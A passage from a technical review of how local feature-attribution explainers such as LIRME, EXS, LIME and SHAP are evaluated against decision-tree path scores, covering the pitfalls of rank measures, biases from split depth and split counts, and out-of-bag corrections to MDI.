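A ranks the features correctly but makes all three look almost equally important. B gets the largest score exactly right but swaps the two smaller ones. Rahnama argues that rank measures suit tabular data, because users usually see the features as a sorted list, and that they allow comparisons between explainers whose scores mean different things. But A's perfect rank correlation depends on gaps of 0.02 and 0.03 between scores, which a second run of a sampling-based explainer could easily reverse.

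Euclidean distance has the opposite weakness, because it depends on scale. Doubling every number in A would leave its rank correlations and cosine similarity unchanged but would move it much further from the reference. This matters for path frequencies because they always sum to 1, while an explainer's scores can have any sum.

Neither Spearman nor Kendall gives extra weight to the top of the list. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) illustrates this with 26 features: swapping the first two lowers each measure as much as swapping the last two, though a user would care far more about the first two. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top. It finds the share of features the two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages these shares, with smaller weights further down the list.

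*Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) used RBO to compare TreeSHAP with treeinterpreter, the package that computes path value scores. The median RBO was 0.77 over the whole list, 0.65 for the top five features and 0.61 for the top three. An evaluator who took path value scores as the reference would therefore have scored TreeSHAP lower, often because the two methods ranked the features that users look at first differently.

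### References that are mostly zero

The search document from the earlier sections has four features on its path. MQ2008, the dataset it comes from, has 46 features, so the other 42 tie at zero in any path reference. Rank correlations give all the tied features their average rank.

Consider an explainer that puts the four path features at the top and gives each of the other 42 some small, distinct number. Against a frequency reference, in which the four features score 0.25 each, no explanation without ties can do better. Its Spearman correlation is still only 0.49. With $k$ features tied at the top of the reference and the other $d-k$ tied at zero, the ceiling for an explanation without ties is

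$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3k(d-k)}{d^2-1}}.$$

The maximum for a path with a single feature is 0.25. For the four-feature path, Kendall's formula as given above has a maximum of $168/1035 = 0.16$, and the common variant $\tau_b$, which corrects for ties, has a maximum of 0.40.

Zeros can also inflate a correlation. Suppose the reference gives four features different nonzero scores, an explainer ranks those four in reverse order, and both give the other 42 features zero. The Spearman correlation is still 0.995, because the shared zeros outweigh the reversal. An explainer that gets the order of the four features completely wrong can therefore score twice as high as one that makes no mistakes, just because it returns zeros.

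Sundararajan and Taly (2018) found this effect in practice in *A Note about*, their response to a model randomization test. The test had used integrated gradients, which attributes a network's output to pixels by adding up gradients between a black image and the real one. Nearly 80% of the pixels in the test's images of digits are black, and integrated gradients gives black pixels zero attribution whatever the network does. The attributions therefore seemed almost unchanged after the network was scrambled, with Spearman correlations near 1. When Sundararajan and Taly correlated only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

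Their fix does not carry over neatly to decision paths. The search document's four frequencies are all equal, so a correlation among those four features alone is undefined. Dropping the other features also would not penalize an explainer for crediting features the path never tests. It seems better to report two numbers, the share of the credit that goes to features off the path and the agreement in order among the features on it.

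Top-K AUC has a related problem. With $K = 10$ and four features on the path, six of the ten features labeled important are picked arbitrarily from those tied at zero. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, an explanation that ranks the four path features first has an expected AUC of only $(4 + 6 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.70$. The expected AUC is 0.90 for $K = 5$ and 0.60 for $K = 20$.

### Signed and absolute scores

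An evaluator must also decide whether to rank features by signed or absolute scores. In the loan tree, a borrower with low income and low debts has path value scores of $+0.10$ for income and $-0.40$ for debt. Age, which the path does not test, has a score of zero. The path frequencies are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for age.

An explainer that returned the path value scores exactly would have a signed Spearman correlation of 0 with the frequencies, because debt would fall from first to last in the ranking. With absolute values, the correlation would be 0.87. Since frequencies are never negative, absolute values are the sensible choice for this reference.

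But absolute values hide errors of direction. An explainer that reported $-0.10$ for income and $+0.40$ for debt would also score 0.87, although its output would imply that the borrower's low debts made a default more likely. In the randomization test, Sundararajan and Taly found that the correlation over all pixels fell to 0 when they kept the signs. The path value score has signs, so an evaluator could compute the measure with and without them, or check separately how often the signs agree.

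### LIRME and EXS on a search dataset

Rahnama and Bütepage applied these measures to two explainers that adapt LIME to ranking models. LIRME (Locally Interpretable Ranking Model Explanations), by Verma and Ganguly, divides each feature's values into quartiles. For every altered copy of a document, it draws a random quartile for each feature and encodes the feature as 1 if the draw matches the document's own quartile and 0 otherwise. It then fits a linear model to the ranking model's scores, with a LASSO penalty that can set coefficients to exactly zero.

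EXS (Explainable Search), by Singh and Anand, replaces a random set of features with their averages and fits a linear support vector regression. Its target is the relative gap between the altered document and the top-scoring document for the query:

$$y' = \frac{S_{\max} - S(d')}{S_{\max}}.$$

When $S_{\max}$ is positive, the target in this form falls as the document's score rises. A feature that raises the score therefore gets a negative weight, so an evaluator has to flip the signs before comparing signed weights with path value scores.

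MQ2008 consists of web-search queries and documents with relevance grades. Rahnama and Bütepage trained a single decision tree of depth 4 and a LambdaMART model with three trees. They explained the models' predictions for 1,963 test documents from 156 queries, using 2,000 samples per explanation. The table gives their reported averages, where "path value" is their "impurity" reference. The standard deviations across documents ranged from 0.07 to 0.16 for Spearman, from 0.08 to 0.12 for AUC and from 0.02 to 0.15 for Euclidean similarity.

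| Model | Measure | Path value: LIRME | Path value: EXS | Path frequency: LIRME | Path frequency: EXS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Spearman | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.291 | 0.30 |
| Tree | Top-5 AUC | 0.652 | 0.697 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Tree | Euclidean similarity | 0.825 | 0.848 | 0.61 | 0.626 |
| LambdaMART | Spearman | 0.122 | 0.12 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| LambdaMART | Top-5 AUC | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.595 |
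| LambdaMART | Euclidean similarity | 0.819 | 0.743 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Rahnama and Bütepage conclude that EXS explains the tree more accurately and that LIRME explains LambdaMART more accurately under every measure. Their table contradicts the claim about LambdaMART, since EXS has the higher AUC with both references.

Most of the differences are also tiny. LIRME's lead over EXS in Spearman correlation on LambdaMART is 0.002 with one reference and 0.007 with the other. The standard deviations across documents are about 0.15, so leads this small are within the sampling error even for averages over 1,963 documents. The one sizeable gap is in Euclidean similarity to the path value scores, 0.819 against 0.743.

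Rahnama and Bütepage call all the Spearman correlations negligible and argue that both explainers need a better design wherever the order of features matters. I think this is too harsh for the tree. Their diagram shows that the whole tree has seven leaves and uses only five features. Each path involves between one and four different features, so the maximum correlation for an explanation without ties is between 0.25 and 0.49, depending on the path. The average maximum is about 0.38 when leaves are weighted by their share of the training rows, and both explainers reached about 0.30. (This assumes 46 features. With the 49 that Rahnama and Bütepage report, the average maximum is 0.37.) The comparison is rough because LIRME's penalty can produce exact zeros, and an explanation with exact zeros can exceed the maximum for one without ties.

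Ties also explain their finding that AUC fell steadily as $K$ grew from 1 to 20. On the tree, the average ceiling for the top-5 AUC is about 0.75 with random tie-breaking, not far above the 0.65 to 0.70 in the table.

The Euclidean results are harder to interpret because Rahnama and Bütepage do not give the formula that turns a distance into a similarity. Rahnama later used $1/(\epsilon + \text{distance})$ with a tiny $\epsilon$, which can be far larger than 1. If the 2022 figures come from the common formula $1/(1 + \text{distance})$, an all-zero explanation would have an average similarity of about 0.79 to the path values and 0.59 to the frequencies. LIRME and EXS scored only 0.02 to 0.05 more than that.

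The same arithmetic may explain a trend that puzzled Rahnama and Bütepage. With the frequency reference, documents with longer paths had higher Euclidean similarity, but no such trend appeared for AUC or Spearman. A path that tests $k$ different features once each has a frequency vector with Euclidean norm $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 1 for one feature and 0.5 for four. Explanations with small scores therefore get closer to the reference as the path gets longer, even if they are no more accurate.

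The tree diagram also shows how to correct the worked example from the previous section. The search document ends in a leaf with a value of 0.659, so the missing fourth change in node value is $+0.070$.

The LambdaMART half of the study has a more basic problem, since Rahnama and Bütepage report a test NDCG of about 0.066, which is too low for a useful ranking model. NDCG, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, is 1 when the most relevant documents come first. In a list of 13 documents, about the average here, ranking the only relevant document last would still give an NDCG of 0.26 if the score covers the whole list. The reported figure may reflect a cutoff, queries without relevant documents or a mistake.

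The minimum leaf size also conflicts with the plotted path lengths. If each leaf holds at least 15% of the training rows, a tree can have at most six leaves and its paths at most five splits, but the plotted paths have 8 to 20. The low NDCG makes the results a poor guide to how LIRME and EXS perform on models that people would use, though it does not invalidate the test, because a bad model can still have faithful explanations.

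Rahnama and Bütepage suggest that the lower correlations for LambdaMART may reflect its greater complexity. However, the two models' reference scores contain different numbers of zeros and so have different maximum possible correlations, which means the drop from 0.30 to 0.12 can't be attributed to complexity alone.

### Three ranking datasets and eight explanation types

In their 2024 LambdaMART study, Rahnama and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale. They explained 607 documents from MQ2008, 3,479 from Microsoft's Web10K, which has 137 features, and 462 from Yahoo's ranking dataset, which has 699. Their models were much stronger, with an NDCG for the top five results of 0.46 to 0.75 across the datasets.

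The eight explanation types were LIRME, three versions of EXS, LIME, KernelSHAP, LPI and a baseline that gives each feature a random number between −1 and 1. EXS (S) uses a transformed score as its target, EXS (B) uses whether the altered document would still place among the top results, and EXS (R) uses its rank among them. LIRME and EXS both used quartile sampling this time, so their comparison was no longer affected by different ways of altering documents.

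Only the path frequency score remained as a path reference. Rahnama and colleagues averaged it over all trees, ranked every explanation by absolute values and computed Kendall's $\tau$:

| Explanation | MQ2008 | Web10K | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRME | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| EXS (S) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| EXS (B) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| EXS (R) | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
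| KernelSHAP | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| LPI | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP does best on MQ2008, and LPI does best on Web10K and Yahoo. None of the explainers made for ranking comes first on any dataset. LIME does worse than LIRME on MQ2008 and Web10K but better on Yahoo, so even the order of two closely related methods depends on the data. On Web10K, EXS (R) does no better than random numbers. Different explainers do best on the study's other tests, most of which change feature values, and Rahnama and colleagues conclude that no explainer is faithful on every measure and dataset.

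LPI's strong results may come partly from features that the model never uses. Changing such a feature leaves the output unchanged, so LPI gives it exactly zero, and so does the path frequency score. LIRME and EXS estimate their weights from random samples and will often give an unused feature a small nonzero weight. If the Yahoo model ignores many of its 699 features, these shared zeros would help LPI there for the same reason that they inflated the correlations in the image example. Scoring only the features that the model uses somewhere would show how much of LPI's lead remains.

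Rahnama and colleagues also measured agreement between the explainers, using Kendall's $\tau$ on the most important half of the features. LIRME and EXS (S) reached 0.8 on MQ2008, which is unsurprising because they share their sampling and have similar targets. LPI and KernelSHAP reached 0.6 on all three datasets. Most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.6.

The explainers agree with the path frequencies about as well as they agree with each other, although the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets of features. On these figures alone, the frequency score looks like another explainer with its own tendencies.

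In a final analysis, Rahnama and colleagues took the top $K$ features of each explanation and found their median depth across all the trees. They expected this depth to rise with $K$ because they assumed that important features tend to be near the root. It did for most explainers. For EXS (R), however, the median depth stayed flat on Web10K and fell on Yahoo. LIME was also an exception on Yahoo, where the features it ranked highly tended to be close to the root.

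In this analysis, a feature has the same depth for every document. An explainer could therefore produce the expected rise by giving every document the same list of features, sorted by depth, so the rise is not evidence that its explanations are right for individual documents.

### A list that ignores the case

The random baseline scores zero because it contains no information about the model. An explainer that scores higher contains some information about which features the model uses, but that information could be purely global. Testing for local information requires a control that is based on the model but does not vary with the case.

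The simplest baseline explains every case with the same list of how often the whole ensemble splits on each feature. Rahnama and colleagues had plotted such counts as a measure of global importance, and found them spread more evenly over the features in MQ2008 than in the other two datasets. The list could score well against path frequencies, because every document passes the root split of every tree. If paths are six splits long, at least a sixth of the total in each frequency vector is the same for all documents.

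The small tree from the 2022 study shows how well. It splits twice on one feature, a text-match score for the URL, and once on each of four others. Compare this fixed list with the path frequencies in each of the seven leaves, weighting the leaves by their share of the training rows:

| Explanation of the depth-4 tree | Average Spearman with path frequency |
|---|---|
| LIRME | 0.29 |
| EXS | 0.30 |
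| Fixed split counts, with random small numbers for unused features | 0.37 |
| Fixed split counts, with zeros for unused features | 0.68 |

The version with random small numbers also needs an order for the four features with one split each. Here, the title feature nearest the root comes first, followed by the number of slashes in the URL. Even this version scores higher than both explainers and almost reaches the ceiling of 0.38. On this tree, a high score would not have shown that an explainer's attributions reflected the individual document. Large ensembles have more varied paths, so the fixed list might score lower there, but without the control we can't tell how much of KernelSHAP's 0.57 or LPI's 0.58 is local.

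*BASED-XAI* (2022) used a similar control in another kind of test. It removed features from cases in the order given either by each case's own explanation or by one global ranking. On a dataset of incomes, the individual explanations made the curves steeper at the start, so they contained information that the global ranking lacked. A related control for path scores would give each document the explanation of another document from the same query. If the average similarity barely fell, the explanations would not reflect the individual paths.

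Differences between explainers should also be compared with a noise floor, which is how much one explainer's results change when it is rerun with a different random seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports this for a random forest that was trained on income data and then frozen. Each person's age was rounded to one of 3, 5 or 10 values before the forest received it. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP across repeated runs. A lead of 0.01 for EXS over LIRME means little until we know how much two runs of LIRME differ.

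The same experiment shows that a rank measure can miss large changes in SHAP values. Depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people had such a change while their predicted class stayed the same. Yet the median Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings stayed above 0.979, and the top three features did not change.

The good scores may also come from the test procedure itself. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) grades explainers by smoothing their attributions into one curve per feature and using the curves to predict. As a control, it smooths the model's raw predictions the same way, without attributions. If the control curves predict as well as the ones from SHAP or LIME, the smoothing explains the good scores. For path scores, the equivalent control would be the all-zero explanation, which nearly matches LIRME and EXS if the guess about their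 Euclidean formula is right.

### Comparisons outside ranking

The general approach is common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as the "white box model check", cites 12 works that use it, and includes decision trees among the models that can supply the reference. Recent tests outside ranking mostly take their references from sources other than decision paths, but they have the same measurement problems.

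*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares explainers with the exact global importances of a glass-box model, one whose workings can be read directly. On that model, KernelSHAP reached a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, while LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of sample count. LIME's top ten features had a Jaccard index of 0.45 with the true top ten (the number of shared features divided by the number in either list). That means about six of the ten were shared, although the paper describes roughly half as wrong. TreeSHAP reached a $\tau$ of 0.884 on a separate XGBoost model, but this figure mixes errors in the explanation with real differences between the two models, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is due to the explainer.

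Measures of overlap and order can disagree on real data too. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Kendall's $\tau$ on those eight was only 0.43, which is not statistically significant with so few features. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

The overlap expected by chance also depends on the number of features. Ayad and colleagues compared treeinterpreter, three versions of SHAP and two surrogate methods on random forests. On the Adult Income data, they report that most of the explainers shared 90% of their top ten features. But their version of the dataset has only 11 features, so any two top-ten lists must share at least nine. Their credit data is more informative because it has 23 features, so two random top-ten lists would share about four. LIME shared six of its top ten with the SHAP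 methods. On their heart disease data, KernelSHAP and treeinterpreter gave the same ten features in the same order, so path value scores and Shapley values can agree closely.

Single trees may look harder to explain than ensembles simply because they use fewer features. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* compared LIME's rankings for selected cases with global SHAP rankings over 31 features. The Spearman correlation was 0.24 for a single decision tree and between 0.72 and 0.83 for a random forest and two boosted models. Rahnama and Bütepage found the reverse when they moved from a tree to LambdaMART. If the single tree ignored most of the 31 features, its SHAP ranking would contain many ties at zero, and LIME could have matched it closely only by producing zeros too.

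Two other approaches build the reference from the model's behaviour on altered inputs, including inputs that follow branches the original case never entered. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance through interventions on the inputs. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) uses logic on boosted trees to look for minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and scores each feature by the share of these sets that contain it. Because these scores are never negative, it compares them with the absolute values of LIME and SHAP scores. Both explainers differed substantially from the exact scores, LIME especially in how it ranked the features. In one example, LIME and the formal method ranked the same feature as most important, while SHAP gave it very little weight.

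## Biases from split depth, split counts and correlated features

A feature's path score can change with the position of its splits in the tree, the number of its splits, and the other features that competed for those splits during training. Some of these effects make the score inaccurate about the model, while others leave it accurate and mislead only readers who want to learn about the data.

### Fever, cough and the order of splits

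Suppose a model gives a disease risk of 80 to patients who have both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20. The tree splits on fever first. A patient with both symptoms passes through nodes with values of 20, 40 and 80, so the path value score gives fever 20 and cough 40. Yet the model treats the two symptoms identically, because swapping them would not change any prediction.

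*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) compares this tree with a second one that adds 10 to the output whenever cough is present. Cough now separates the outputs better than fever does, so a greedy training algorithm puts it at the root. The node values for the same patient become 25, 50 and 90, so cough's credit falls from 40 to 25 even though its effect has grown.

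| Score for a patient with both symptoms | First tree: fever, cough | Second tree: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path value | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Path impurity (variance) | −400, 1600 | 1600, −175 |
| Path frequency | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |
| MDI (variance, all patients) | 400, 800 | 800, 625 |

Shapley values rule out a drop like cough's, a property known as consistency. If $v$ and $v'$ are the expected outputs of the old and new models with the features in $S$ known, Lundberg and colleagues require that

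$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ \text{ for all } S \not\ni i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi'_i \ge \phi_i.$$

Learning about the cough raises the expected output more in the second model than in the first, whether it comes before the fever (25 versus 20) or after it (45 versus 40). The condition therefore holds for cough, but the path value score, the path impurity score and MDI all violate the conclusion.

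The violation can invalidate an evaluation. In the second tree, Shapley values rank cough above fever and path value scores rank fever above cough, so their rank correlation is −1. Changing the patient's symptoms directly supports the Shapley order, since removing the cough lowers the output from 90 to 0, while removing the fever lowers it only to 10.

This happens because a path introduces the features in a single order. In the first tree, fever or cough alone would raise the expected output by 20. The remaining 20 of the rise to 80 appears only when both are known. The path value score gives all of it to the feature that comes second, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. The gap between the first and last splits grows quickly with depth. If the output is 80 only when ten independent coin flips all come up heads, the last split on the path gets 40 and the first gets less than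 0.1. Lundberg and colleagues find this particularly troubling because greedy training tends to put the most important features near the root.

Being split on later can also reduce a feature's credit. If the model instead returns 80 when either symptom is present, the average output is 60. Splitting on fever raises the average to 80, after which cough makes no difference. Path value therefore gives fever 20 and cough 0, although their roles are again identical. Later splits get more credit when features reinforce each other and less when one feature makes another redundant.

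MDI usually gives more credit to splits near the root, because it weights each split by the share of training rows that reach it. Suppose the root split moves every row's node value by 0.2, half of them up and half down, and a deep split reached by 1% of rows moves theirs by 0.5, again half up and half down. The variance reductions are 0.04 and 0.25, but the weighted reductions are 0.04 and 0.0025, so MDI gives the root split 16 times as much credit. For a case that reaches the deep split, path value gives the deep split 2.5 times as much credit as the root. Both results are reasonable, because the deep split matters a great deal to a few cases.

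MDI still depends on split order despite its weights, as the fever and cough trees show. This follows from Li and colleagues' identity, in which MDI is the average of path value scores multiplied by outcomes. In the first tree, only patients with both symptoms have a nonzero outcome, so MDI is $80 \times 20/4 = 400$ for fever and $80 \times 40/4 = 800$ for cough, the same ratio as those patients' path value scores.

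### How much depth matters in practice

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was to divide it equally. Fewer people gave more to fever, which the tree splits on first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the path value score does.

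A larger study in *Explainable AI for Trees* used four small models with three patients each. Lundberg and colleagues collected answers from 33 people and used the consensus as the reference. Shapley-based methods matched it almost perfectly in all 12 scenarios, while Saabas's method differed clearly in several of the nonlinear ones. The answers are good evidence that people expect features with equal roles to get equal credit, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because an explanation can match people's intuition without matching the model.

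In the same work, Lundberg and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on 21 measures, using three types of model trained on kidney disease data. TreeSHAP did best overall, and did best again on two synthetic datasets. Eighteen of the measures test how keeping or removing highly ranked features affects the model's output or accuracy. The other three are running time, additivity and guaranteed consistency, which Saabas's method lacks by definition. The results of Saabas's method came closer to TreeSHAP's as the number of trees grew.

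Lundberg and Lee also grouped 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study by the attributions for their predicted cognitive scores. Groups based on Shapley values accounted for more of the variation in the actual scores than groups based on path values. That makes Shapley values more useful for finding subgroups, but a method could produce better groups without describing the model more accurately.

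For random forests, path value scores and SHAP values may differ little in practice. In *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, Loecher and Qi (2021) compared the two on 164 classification problems and found that they correlated very highly, both for single cases and globally, and led to similar rankings. Sutera and colleagues found average correlations near 1 on images of digits, even when the training algorithm could choose among all features at every split, though agreement on individual images varied more.

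A likely reason is that the trees of a forest test the same features in different orders, so averaging over trees also partly averages over orders. A single tree has no such averaging, so the depth bias is a greater concern for results like those of Rahnama and Bütepage on one depth-4 tree than for path value scores from a forest of 1,000 trees.

### What split counts reward

The path frequency score counts a split equally at any depth, so it stayed at 0.5 for both symptoms in both trees. The global split count for cough, however, falls from two to one as cough's effect grows, because each tree in the published example has one split at the root and two below it.

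Counting splits also ignores how much each split changes the output, as one of those lower splits shows. The first tree splits patients without fever by cough because their outputs differ slightly, but Lundberg and colleagues round both outputs to 0. For these patients, the root split on fever lowers the output by 20 and the cough split barely changes it, yet path frequency gives each feature 0.5.

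Features with many possible thresholds have a further advantage. A path can test a yes/no feature only once, since all the cases that continue have the same answer, so on a path with ten splits its path frequency is at most 0.1. If being a smoker raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.5 and nine splits on age raise it by 0.01 each, path value gives smoking 0.50 and age 0.09, but path frequency gives smoking 0.1 and age 0.9. There may be many age splits because the tree is approximating a gentle slope and each split can produce only one jump.

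The training algorithm also splits more often by chance on features with many distinct values, because they have more thresholds to choose from. A feature with 20 distinct values has 19 possible thresholds, and the algorithm picks the best one. If each threshold on a pure-noise feature had an independent 5% chance of looking useful, a yes/no feature would look useful 5% of the time and a feature with 20 values would look useful 62% of the time. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring thresholds divide the rows in similar ways.

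In boosted models, the late trees make both problems worse. Suppose a model has 100 trees, each tree fits the remaining error perfectly, and the model adds a tenth of each tree's output. The first ten trees then account for 65% of the total change in the prediction, and the last 50 account for about 0.5%. An average of path frequencies gives the first ten trees 10% of the weight and the last 50 trees half of it. Those late trees mostly fit the error that remains after earlier trees have captured the main patterns. In noisy data, much of that error is noise, which features with many thresholds fit best.

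### Impurity reductions that arise by chance

If a node holds two training rows with outcomes 0 and 1, any feature that differs between them can separate them and bring the impurity to zero, even if the feature is unrelated to the outcome. More generally, a split never raises the weighted impurity of the training rows, so MDI adds up chance reductions with no negative terms to cancel them.

Li and colleagues point out an extreme case. If every feature is noise and a tree grows until all its leaves are pure, the MDI scores of the noise features add up to the entire variance of the outcomes. They also prove a bound for the less extreme cases. With $n$ training rows, $p$ features, trees of depth at most $d$ and at least $m$ rows per leaf, the expected total MDI of the noise features is at most

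$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

for some constant $C$, even in the least favourable tree. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of each other and of the relevant ones. Deep trees with small leaves come off worst, and random forests normally consist of such trees. In a simulation with 200 rows and four noise features, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50 sharply reduced the noise features' MDI.

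Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, show what MDI measures. They use the regression form of a tree, in which each split supplies one variable, and keep only the variables for splits on feature $j$. The resulting prediction $\hat y^{(j)}$ is the average outcome plus the path value score of $j$. With variance as the impurity, they prove that

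$$\frac{\text{MDI}_j}{\operatorname{Var}(y)} = R^2\bigl(y, \hat y^{(j)}\bigr) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i^{(j)})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that a prediction accounts for. In the first fever and cough tree, the fever splits alone predict 40 for the two groups with fever and 0 for the two without. The outcomes are 80, 0, 0 and 0, so the squared errors sum to 3,200, compared with 4,800 for always predicting the average. $R^2$ is therefore 1 − 3,200/4,800 = 1/3, which equals fever's MDI of 400 divided by the variance of 1,200. The cough splits account for the remaining 2/3 of the variance.

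The formula also explains the optimism of MDI, since $R^2$ measured on the rows that fitted a regression goes up with every added variable, useful or not. For a tree whose splits are fixed in advance, Agarwal and colleagues calculate the size of the effect:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MDI}_j] = \text{MDI}_j^{\text{noiseless}} + \frac{\sigma^2 K_j}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcome and $K_j$ the number of splits on feature $j$. With 1,000 rows and a noise variance of 1, a feature with 50 splits gains 0.05 and a feature with one split gains 0.001. MDI thus partly inherits the bias of split counts. In a real tree the inflation should be worse, because the algorithm chooses splits that happen to fit the noise.

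Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated 120 rows with five features. Only one of them, a yes/no feature, affected the outcome, moving the probability of a positive result from 0.35 to 0.65. That feature had the lowest average MDI of the five. SHAP values also favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories, though they separated signal from noise somewhat better than MDI did.

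Path value scores can also be biased. Loecher trained a random forest to predict survival on the Titanic and included each passenger's ID number as a feature. The absolute path value scores for the ID added up to a sizable total, even after Loecher shuffled the IDs. The ID did not score highly on permutation importance, which measures the loss of accuracy on rows not used in training.

Still, path value has an advantage over path impurity here because, as Loecher notes, its positive and negative contributions can cancel across trees. Impurity reductions along a path always sum to the root's impurity minus the leaf's, and in a fully grown classification forest all the leaves are pure. With balanced classes, the features therefore share a total Gini reduction of about 0.5 for every case. This holds even in a forest trained on noise, although its averaged prediction for a new case will usually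 stay near the base rate.

### Recomputing scores on out-of-bag rows

Each tree in a random forest normally trains on a resample that leaves out about a third of the rows. Recomputing the impurities on these out-of-bag rows is not enough to correct for splits that only fit noise, because chance reductions occur in any finite set of rows. Loecher calculates that a split on an uninformative feature lowers the out-of-bag impurity of a node with $N$ rows by $\sigma^2/N$ on average. Weighting this by the node's share of the rows, $N/n$, gives $\sigma^2/n$ per split, the same inflation as in the formula above. Multiplying each node's impurity by $N/(N-1)$ removes this inflation.

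Li and colleagues correct MDI differently. Their measure, MDI-oob, multiplies path value scores by actual outcomes, as in their identity for ordinary MDI, but averages over the set $O$ of out-of-bag rows:

$$\text{MDI-oob}_j = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} \phi^{\text{val}}_j(x_i)\,y_i.$$

If a split only fitted noise, its changes in node value are unrelated to the outcomes of rows not used to train the tree, so the products of the two tend to cancel.

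To test this, they simulated 1,000 rows with 50 features that had between 2 and 51 distinct values. The five relevant features came from the ten with the fewest values, which is the hardest case for MDI. They also used real genomic measurements with simulated outcomes. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a relevant feature above a noise feature, for classification forests:

| Measure | Simulated, deep trees | Simulated, shallow trees | Genomic, deep trees |
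|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Impurity recomputed on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

MDI ranks the features far worse than chance on the simulated data when the trees are deep. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of permutation importance to the weak signal, since permuting a feature can't lower a model's accuracy much if that accuracy is already low.

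Using only out-of-bag rows also helps SHAP. In Loecher's version of the simulation, it raised the probability from 0.66 with all rows to 0.73. A corrected impurity measure that combines both kinds of rows reached 0.92. On the Titanic data, switching to out-of-bag rows did not remove the ID's importance, because the usual global SHAP score averages absolute values, which cannot cancel out. Multiplying the signed values by the outcomes before averaging did remove it.

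These corrections can make importance rankings less stable because they measure importance on fewer rows. When Agarwal and colleagues ranked genes by their importance for predicting responses to 24 cancer drugs, MDI-oob and permutation importance gave much less stable rankings across 32 data splits than the other methods. Their measure, MDI+, replaces the plain regression with a regularized one and predicts each row from a fit that leaves it out. It gave the most stable top ten genes for 22 of the drugs. Liang and colleagues' Local MDI+ extends the approach to single predictions.

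Most of these corrections produce global scores by averaging over many rows with known outcomes. To get a corrected reference for one case, an evaluator could recompute the node values along its path from out-of-bag rows. But the recomputed scores could then explain a better-calibrated tree than the one in use. For example, if all of a leaf's training rows defaulted but only 70% of its out-of-bag rows did, the scores would add up to 0.70 while the model would still predict 1.00.

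### Which of several similar features gets the credit

In the experiment by Ayad and colleagues, a single tree gave all the importance to one of two matching features, while a forest shared it between them. The single tree favored one feature because, once it had split on the one that separated the training rows slightly better, splitting the resulting groups on the other added little. With a slightly different sample, the tree could have favored the other feature.

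Correlated features can also lose credit to irrelevant ones. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 250 rows with 100 features. Fifty of the features were correlated with each other, and the outcome depended on six of these. As the correlation rose, the correlated features competed for the same splits, so the trees split less often on each of them and more often on the 50 unrelated features. When the correlation was high and the six real features accounted for only 10% of the variation, MDI and TreeSHAP ranked the unrelated features above them. MDI+, MDI-oob and permutation importance still ranked the six highest.

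Crediting only one of two similar features is a serious error when the goal is to find the causes of an illness. But if the goal is to explain what the model did, and the model used only one of the two, the attribution should arguably credit only that one.

The same reply applies to the passenger ID. A forest that splits on the ID uses it, and a different number could change a passenger's predicted chance of survival. An explanation that removed the ID's credit would hide a defect that users ought to know about. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) similarly cautions, about its own correction for features with unstable importance, that calling a feature completely uninformative is often too strong, because a feature of small importance may still contribute within the model.

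Sutera and colleagues observe that masking also affects TreeSHAP. When strong features keep weaker ones out of the splits, TreeSHAP's scores differ from those for an ideal classifier. A faithful explainer's scores should differ in this case, since the ideal classifier is a different model.

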